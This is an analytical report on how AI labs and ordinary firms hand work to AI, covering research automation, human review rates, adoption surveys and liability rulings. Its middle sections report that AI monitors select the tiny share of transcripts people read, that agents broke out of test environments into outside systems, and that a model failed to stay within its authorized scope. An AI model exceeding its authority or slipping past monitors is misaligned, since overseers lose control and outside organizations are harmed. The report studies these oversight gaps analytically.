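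Engineers surely spent more than 11 minutes a day thinking in 2024. Either Claude has taken over part of the thinking, or Anthropic now writes a lot of code that would not have been worth a person's time. A commenter on Kwa's post describes the second possibility, in which a team tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

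Anthropic's ratings of how much Claude does are more informative. The company had its own models rate its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale. Claude "leads" (AL4) on 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% is at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and Anthropic says Claude works fully autonomously on none of the work it measured, which leaves nearly two-thirds at AL3. Many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February, in which case a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work to AL4 within six months.

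Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers likewise told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. It adds that METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, but its agents still need a good deal of help. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That fits Naam's reading of OpenAI's research records.

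### Review: what people still read

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the agents' code has become Anthropic's bottleneck. The company considers this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

AI does far more of the monitoring for harmful behavior than people do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read one in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions.

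Pistillo and colleagues found that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, but that figure covers only this safety monitoring and leaves out engineers who read their own agents' output. If the agents wrote ten times as much to reach the same result, the percentage would fall tenfold even if people checked just as carefully. OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. One person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much full-time.

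It matters more whether the 50 transcripts include the worst ones. AI monitors choose the candidates for human review, so people will probably never see a harmful act that the monitors miss. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the steps in which AI summarizes the flagged transcripts and people read them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which gives the figure of 50, also includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's own assessment of the risk from Claude.

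People can also be slow to act on what the monitors find. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

### Decisions: what the companies reserve for people

Senior staff still set the research direction. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still approve hard-to-reverse steps, such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues say that, because Claude leads 26% of the research, agents are increasingly making safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure doesn't support this, since a person approves the output of every AL4 task. Pistillo and colleagues also say elsewhere that such decisions remain under human control.

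A recent Anthropic project is better evidence that the companies have started to hand over decisions. Agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction. Anthropic has also said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a decision has passed from people to Claude.

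Human approval can also become a formality before anyone changes the rules. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Pistillo and colleagues forecast that companies will complete the handover between 2027 and 2028, based on a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and a post by OpenAI. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away".

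These dates concern what AI will be able to do, not when companies will let it make decisions. OpenAI could meet its target in March 2028 and still require a person to sign off on every release for decades.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the automation of its research, and one way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as previously took two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. A model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost would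 also meet the threshold, but Anthropic says its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this.

Anthropic's position changed within three months. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of its August report.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
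| August | The private version | The central estimate is just under 2, more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 is plausible |
| November 2 | Anthropic's prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | The July models may already have crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
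| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company has met it, judging by the models it expects to build |

Pistillo and colleagues cite the November 2 statement, which the November 10 filing replaced. The newer statement is weaker evidence than it first appears because it relies on forecasts. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

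METR's evidence concerns acceleration that has already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought in November that it had.

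For its wider estimate, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months, or about 17 months if the rate is 1.4.

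METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of it, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former rate, since the total increase was from 1 to 1.9 and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. The benchmarks favor tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

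Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls in October. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

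Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

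### Competition and the decision to pause

Pistillo and colleagues expect firms to complete the handover under pressure from competition and from the time that agents spend waiting for people. AI companies believe that an early lead could become permanent. Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

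Observer reports that Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic will struggle to find much of that money unless its sales keep growing quickly.

Even so, both companies held back work in 2026, after AI agents broke out of their test environments and got into outside organizations' systems. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.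 It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

A pure race would not produce these decisions, but they were not purely strategic choices either. A model that exceeds its authority has failed a reliability test, so OpenAI may have found that GPT-6.1 Astra was below the threshold for release. Both companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and new regulation if they carried on as before. The pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without losing its place in the industry, but not that it would stop once its agents behaved well.

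The pauses also seem to have caused little delay. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, so the company kept producing new models around its pause. In October, METR still measured a pace about twice the earlier one. By November, OpenAI's researchers were using several agent workdays for each workday of their own.

A longer slowdown would depend on rivals. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an open statement on pacing that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone, and it released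 two more models on November 9.

Anthropic's seven founders are unusually well placed to resist investors. After the listing, they will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes. Shareholders could not easily force them to speed up, so their reluctance to slow down unless rivals do too suggests that competition and the need for capital matter more than shareholder votes. In *AI 2027* the leading company can slow down only because the state restrains its competitors, and Anthropic is in much the same position.

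### What an insurer can learn from this

AI companies handed over execution first, then most safety monitoring, and are now starting to hand over decisions. An insurer would probably follow the same order, but it could not rely on so little human review. If it settled 10,000 claims a day and its staff read one file in a million, they would see about one claim every 14 weeks. Anthropic can accept reviewing such a small share because engineers also see much of the agents' work as they use it, and because a failed experiment usually harms nobody outside the company. No insurance employee would use the result of a settled claim, so the customer would be the first to notice an error.

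An insurer also can't yet buy the agents behind the latest figures, because METR linked most of the acceleration to internal models that Anthropic had not released. The way an AI company operates now therefore gives other firms some notice of what they could do later, but how much notice depends on when the company chooses to sell its models.

The Decoder describes three scenarios from Anthropic, including one in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of the work's direction. An insurer like this would have almost no claims handlers, but people would still decide which storms to insure against and which claims to dispute.

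Companies have incentives to report high numbers in some cases and low numbers in others. Anthropic sells Claude, so a prospectus that shows revenue per employee rising from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year also advertises the product. Growth in demand explains part of that rise, so an insurer that bought the same agents should not expect a similar gain. The incentive is reversed for safety thresholds, because crossing one brings burdensome obligations. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below a factor of 2, when the figures in its private report implied a factor of 1.97. A director at an insurer might similarly tell investors that AI runs the claims department and tell the regulator that people do.

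## What surveys and company records show about other firms

Most of the evidence about firms outside the AI industry comes from surveys, because few of these firms publish records as detailed as Anthropic's. Recent estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a quarter to almost nine in ten, mainly because the surveyors asked different people different questions.

### How many firms use AI

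The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys. It sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and works through a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions". An insurer whose marketing staff drafted leaflets with a chatbot could honestly have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

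Among businesses with 250 or more employees, about 12% said they used AI in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Most of that increase comes from a change in the question's wording, so joining the two series greatly overstates the growth in adoption.

The figures since the change are easier to compare. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's results, the share of all employers using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, about eight percentage points a year, half of American employers would be using AI for something by late 2029.

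The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The new term seems to have confused few people, since the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Altiorem's *Firm data on AI* gives their results by country: 78% of firms in the United States used some AI technology, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports an index based on the spending records of businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its training program for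 small-business owners. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations around the world.

Two further estimates help explain the differences. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census survey to count employees as well as firms, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individual workers.

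| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | American employers, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same employers, weighted by number of employees | The same | 32% |
| Allen | American workers, November 2025 | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| FRED Blog | Ramp's business customers, September 2026 | Paying an AI company | More than half |
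| Yotzov and colleagues | American executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any AI technology | 78% |
| The Tribune | Graduates of Goldman Sachs's program, August 2026 | Use of AI in the business | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey's respondents, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Almost 90% |

Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting the Census results by employees raises the rate from 18% to 32%. Executives reported a rate of 78% in the same months. The remaining gap must come from differences in the questions, the periods they covered and the people who answered.

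Owners who have taken a Goldman Sachs course, or who answer a consultant's questions about AI, are probably keener on AI than most. The Census Bureau's figure is the best guide to the typical firm because the bureau samples from all employers outside farming, but only about 10% of the businesses it contacted for the more detailed questions replied. Ramp's data are not affected by careless answers, but they miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's index would count an insurer that bought one subscription as a user, but not one whose entire staff used a free chatbot.

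Insurers are in one of the sectors that use AI most. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in early May, compared with 19.8% of all firms and about 14% of retailers. In Ramp's data, finance and insurance also ranks just behind the information sector, which includes software and publishing.

### From using AI to handing over work

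None of these percentages measures a handover from people to AI. Bonney and colleagues asked firms what they did with AI, and the answers mostly describe the first stage, in which AI advises. Staff used generative AI mainly to write or edit text, look things up and analyze documents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

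Some of this use began without any decision by management. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it as a business. Bonney and colleagues conclude that managers introduce AI in some firms and workers introduce it in others. When workers start using AI on their own, as with the doctors who consult ChatGPT, it gains no authority to act for the firm.

Small businesses show the same gap between use and dependence. Only 15% of the owners in Goldman Sachs's survey said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 18% of those using AI had agents, and 73% spent less than $100 a month or used free tools. Almost three-quarters of the businesses using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it.

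Larger firms don't necessarily spend much more on AI per employee. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 748 American finance executives conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee, which is about the price of a year's chatbot subscription.

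McKinsey's survey gives the clearest sign that firms are moving toward agents. Among organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share "scaling" agents in one or more functions rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Among smaller organizations, it stayed at 22%. But in any single function, such as IT or human resources, no more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents. A large insurer could count toward the 40% because its IT department uses agents to reset passwords, even if people still settle every claim.

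McKinsey's question also doesn't distinguish agents whose work people check from agents whose work nobody checks. An insurer would count as "scaling" whether its handlers correct every file or its agents pay claims without human review.

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had constrained their use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey explains that the price of each token has fallen, but the number of tokens firms use has risen faster. An agent that reads a whole claim file, checks its work and tries again uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question.

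### What changed after firms adopted AI

According to the summary of *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. At that average, an insurer with a hundred claims staff would lose less than one job by the end of 2028. By October 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI is doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

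Executives made those forecasts before the agents of 2026 came out and may revise them. They also use AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, so they may not know what it can do. Employees in the same study expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%, so at least one group must be wrong about the direction.

Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives credited AI with raising labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staff numbers that the same executives attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in most other sectors. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind real improvements, which would fit the early part of the J-curve. Alternatively, executives may overestimate the benefits of something they chose to buy.

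The profit figures in McKinsey's survey have the same two explanations. Eighty percent of respondents said AI made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Just 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others.

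That difference matches the history of factory motors, which paid off once owners changed the factory layout. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group contains 92 people who judged for themselves how much profit came from AI. Managers who have rebuilt a department have a motive to believe it worked. Richer firms may also find it easier to pay for both AI and the redesign.

Firms have been much better at predicting whether they will use AI than at predicting what it will do to their workforce. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares businesses' plans in the Census survey with what they reported six months later. On average, the plans were within two percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI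 to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction. If they overestimated by the same proportion, about 17% will report one in 2027.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job losses if they used AI across many functions and invested in changing their operations. After controlling for this, they found no significant link between job losses and staff using AI for individual tasks. This suggests that an insurer could give every claims handler a chatbot without cutting jobs, and that jobs are at risk once it rebuilds the claims process around AI agents. AI-related job losses were rare, occurring in 2% of firms. McKinsey's 14% is higher partly because many of its respondents work for very large companies.

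Expectations also differed by firm size and type of job. Finance executives at large companies expected AI to reduce their staff in 2026, while those at small companies expected to hire a few more people. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that together these changes would cut total employment by less than 0.4%. The executives expected the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years. At an insurer, the people who type claim details into the system would be more exposed than those who negotiate repair bills with roofers.

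### Why executives adopt, or hold back

About 80% of McKinsey's respondents said that their organizations wanted AI to make them more efficient. Firms that gained the most usually wanted growth or new products as well. Baslandze and colleagues similarly found that productivity gains were more closely associated with wanting to develop better products or reach customers than with wanting to cut costs.

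The finance executives also explained why some firms had not invested. In 42% of cases they considered the technology too immature, and in 36% their workforce had no training to use it. The first reason concerns whether AI is capable enough, and the second whether the firm has made the changes needed to use it. Both obstacles could shrink within a few years, though a manager who simply distrusts AI might also call it immature.

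Firms' stated reasons for adopting AI can tell us little about its effects. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. According to TechInformed, common motives included improving quality, replacing outdated processes, automating labor and offering a wider range of products. Industries that stressed automating labor did not see a statistically significant relative fall in labor's contribution to output growth. The firms may have failed to automate, or may have automated some tasks and kept the people for others, but industry-level data are too coarse to show which.

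Competitive pressure is the hardest motive to find in company documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 risks from AI. Almost none mentioned the danger of companies racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The companies may still feel pressure to race. An insurer that dropped its claims reviewers because a rival had done so would be unlikely to say so in its annual report.

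Orders from executives are easier to document. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. No rival forced Shopify to adopt this rule, and it applied whether or not AI was good enough for a given job, so it looks like a strategic choice. But the memo also warned that a company that stood still would fail, which is an argument about competition. Strategic choice and competition are hard to separate even when an executive explains his reasons at length.

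Executives can also attribute cuts they wanted to make anyway to AI, which sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. A company that fears its unions or customers might instead avoid mentioning AI. Surveys that ask firms how many jobs they have lost to AI could therefore overcount or undercount them.

### Firms that took work back

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, and settled requests in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, which is about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents.

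By these figures, each of those agents would have handled about 150 chats every working day, so many of the chats must have been short, simple questions, comparable to a pet claim with a clear invoice.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept its AI assistant, which still handled most chats. This partial reversal concerned how many people to keep alongside the AI.

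Within a month, Klarna could measure the wages and minutes it had saved. Poor service shows up later, when customers complain or leave. In the rule for dropping a reviewer, a firm can see *w* and *d* at once but may need a year to estimate *e* and *L*. An insurer would take longer than Klarna to detect poor service, because many customers make no claim for years.

McDonald's also stopped a handover, at an earlier stage. It had tested an IBM system that took spoken orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs, and in 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off that summer. The company said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. Stopping was easy because the staff who cooked and handed out the food were still there and could go back to taking orders.

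How hard it is to reverse a move to AI depends mostly on whether people who can do the work are still available. Klarna could recruit customer service staff within months. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts linked to a voice bot in August 2025, after its union objected and before most of those employees had left. An insurer that had stopped training senior adjusters five years earlier would have nobody to call back.

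These three cases show that a board can move a function toward AI operation and then part of the way back within about fifteen months. Scenarios that treat each stage as permanent leave out such reversals. The companies used systems from 2025 or earlier, so the cases are little evidence about the newest agents.

### Companies with no employees

New firms can avoid having to replace staff by never hiring any. A Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times in November 2026 describes an entrepreneur whose start-up had no employees but already had a drug in animal tests. AI agents had driven the choice of disease, the research and the design of the trials. The founders of another biotech company, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, have given an agent a budget of about $500,000 to build a laboratory, including ordering the instruments and instructing contractors.

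Each of these start-ups has at least one founder who works, so they are not quite the companies without human workers that Cotton-Barratt imagines for 2032. A London founder told the newspaper that he and his partner had wondered whether other people would "just slow us down". Each man now has five screens of agents working through complex tasks. They avoid the delays of waiting for other colleagues, but the work is still limited by how fast the two of them can respond. Agents produce work overnight, and the founder said that checking it and assigning new tasks can be exhausting. Ziv Reichert, a venture capitalist, said that he had never been busier, because AI gives him more information and so more decisions to make.

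The founders still review and decide, so these firms are at the stage where AI executes and people check. An insurer that copied them would have two people reading every claim its AI agents prepared, and their reading speed would limit its growth.

Some evidence suggests that AI is increasing the number of new firms. In the United States, weekly applications to start a business never averaged 80,000 in the fifteen years to 2019, but have almost always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Applications had already surged during the pandemic, so AI can't explain the whole rise. In Britain, the number of new application software companies rose 40% to 28,100 in the first half of 2026. Registering a company is easy, though, and many of these firms will never have a customer.

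Kommersant, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the number of one-person start-ups in China had grown by half in a year to more than 7 million. Honghub, a Chinese business incubator, found that more than half earned under $1,000 a month. With earnings that low, many are probably side jobs, and the 7 million may include companies that barely use AI.

Growth may also require employees. Yuri Ammosov, who runs a machine-learning center for investment at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, told Kommersant that these businesses grow well until their annual turnover reaches about 10 million rubles, on the order of $100,000, after which people become cheaper than AI again. Kommersant does not explain how he reached that figure, and others it interviewed described Russian firms of three to five people with turnover in the hundreds of millions of rubles. Vincent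 Huguet, who co-founded a platform for freelancers, expects many start-ups to need staff because products and marketing made by AI tend to look alike. He says they will also need good salespeople to reach clients whom other companies' agents are flooding with spam.

Executives' claims need similar care. Avinav Nigam, founder of the recruitment company TERN Group, which employs about 400 people, told Khaleej Times that he already sees companies of ten people doing what a hundred used to do.

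Low barriers to entry also make it hard for these firms to keep what they earn. Joan Burkovic, who runs a French start-up, said that his company changes its product several times a week, and that a company can now grow quickly and fail even faster. If anyone can copy a business within days, competition will force firms to pass most of their savings on wages to customers. That would explain how there can be so many companies when few of them earn much.

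Licensing and capital rules protect insurers from this kind of entry, but a two-person start-up could sell an established insurer software that estimates roof damage or drafts letters to customers. The insurer would then hand over part of its work to software by changing suppliers. If it had paid an outside firm of adjusters to do that work, its own headcount would not change.

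## Liability, labor resistance and regulation

An insurer that replaces its adjusters with a supplier's software must still answer for wrong decisions, keep a human board and deal with the staff who lose their jobs. Each obligation can delay the handover to AI, limit it or leave humans with a nominal role. A requirement to give a year's notice before layoffs delays it. A rule that only a licensed adjuster may refuse a claim limits it for as long as the rule lasts. If the adjuster refuses every claim the software flags, the insurer follows the rule on paper, but AI makes the decision.

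### Who pays when an agent errs

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It rejected the "remarkable" suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

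Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, about US$600 at the time. If reviewing an answer costs $6, as in the earlier rule for dropping a reviewer, a reviewer would have to prevent one such error in every 100 conversations to be worth the money. Moffatt won partly because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that could document thorough testing might have a defense, so this kind of liability encourages firms to test their agents at least as much as to keep reviewers.

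Human review isn't possible where AI answers millions of people. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a German ruling in June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though users could have checked them. The essay estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but no staff could check even a hundredth as many. If the ruling stands, Google will have to improve the AI or withdraw it. The essay predicts that liability will make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, which would keep people doing that work as well as checking it.

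Courts don't always hold the company liable for its AI's errors. City News Service reports a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity to make an offer, so its promise did not bind the developer. Neither this first-instance judgment nor the British Columbia decision binds other courts, so an insurer that operates in several countries can't yet tell how much of an agent's error it will have to pay for.

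Bad publicity can have the same effect as a court order. A chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's car for the full amount he owed on his loan. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records that the dealership withdrew the offer, then honored it after press coverage. The dealership now lets only people handle buybacks, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

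### When a firm says that a person decided

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use hiring software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that he inferred the rejections were automated because many came immediately or in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability.

An early ruling let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acts as its customers' agent. The law firm Akin explains that customers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and that the ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making authority the software had. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin added that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, regardless of its customers' liability (Maatman, Brown and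 Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She has not ruled on whether the software discriminated.

If this theory survives a trial, suppliers will face more liability as their software makes more of the decisions. They could respond by improving the software, or by asking recruiters to click "approve" before each rejection. Workday already says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. A court could test such a claim by examining how often recruiters depart from the software's recommendations and how long they spend on each one.

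Meta employees are having more trouble getting that kind of evidence. They allege that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave and that Meta used the scores to choose whom to lay off (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Meta says such decisions are "made by people". In July, Judge William Orrick declined to block the 26 disputed dismissals. The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026) quotes him on the employees: "They were not in the rooms". He also saw serious questions in the case, and the employees may still win.

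Both cases concern the decision stage and give companies a reason to keep a person nominally involved in it. The company controls the records that would show whether the person did anything. An insurer could therefore lower its legal risk by having a manager sign each dismissal its software proposes, without changing who gets dismissed.

### What liability insurance covers

Most firms insure against lawsuits, so a court award raises a firm's own loss per error only if its policy doesn't pay. Until recently, ordinary policies covered harm caused by AI because nothing in them excluded it. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harm arising from generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as any system trained on data that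 can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim has made a professional error, which general liability policies usually don't cover, so AI exclusions in other policies matter more to it. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, and National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one from Hamilton Select that removes cover for professional claims involving any use of generative AI.

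Suppose a rare claims error costs an insurer $1 million, and reviewers prevent one such error in every 100,000 claims. At $6 a review, preventing one error costs $600,000. If the insurer's own policy pays all but the first $100,000 of the loss, the insurer saves money by dropping the reviewers. If the policy excludes such errors, the insurer bears the full $1 million and should keep the reviewers. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the premium would rise after a few such errors.

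It is unclear how many policies will contain the exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company sells cover for the excluded risks. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusions and still didn't know by July 2026 how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the journal that she expects insurers to adopt some version quickly, though some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

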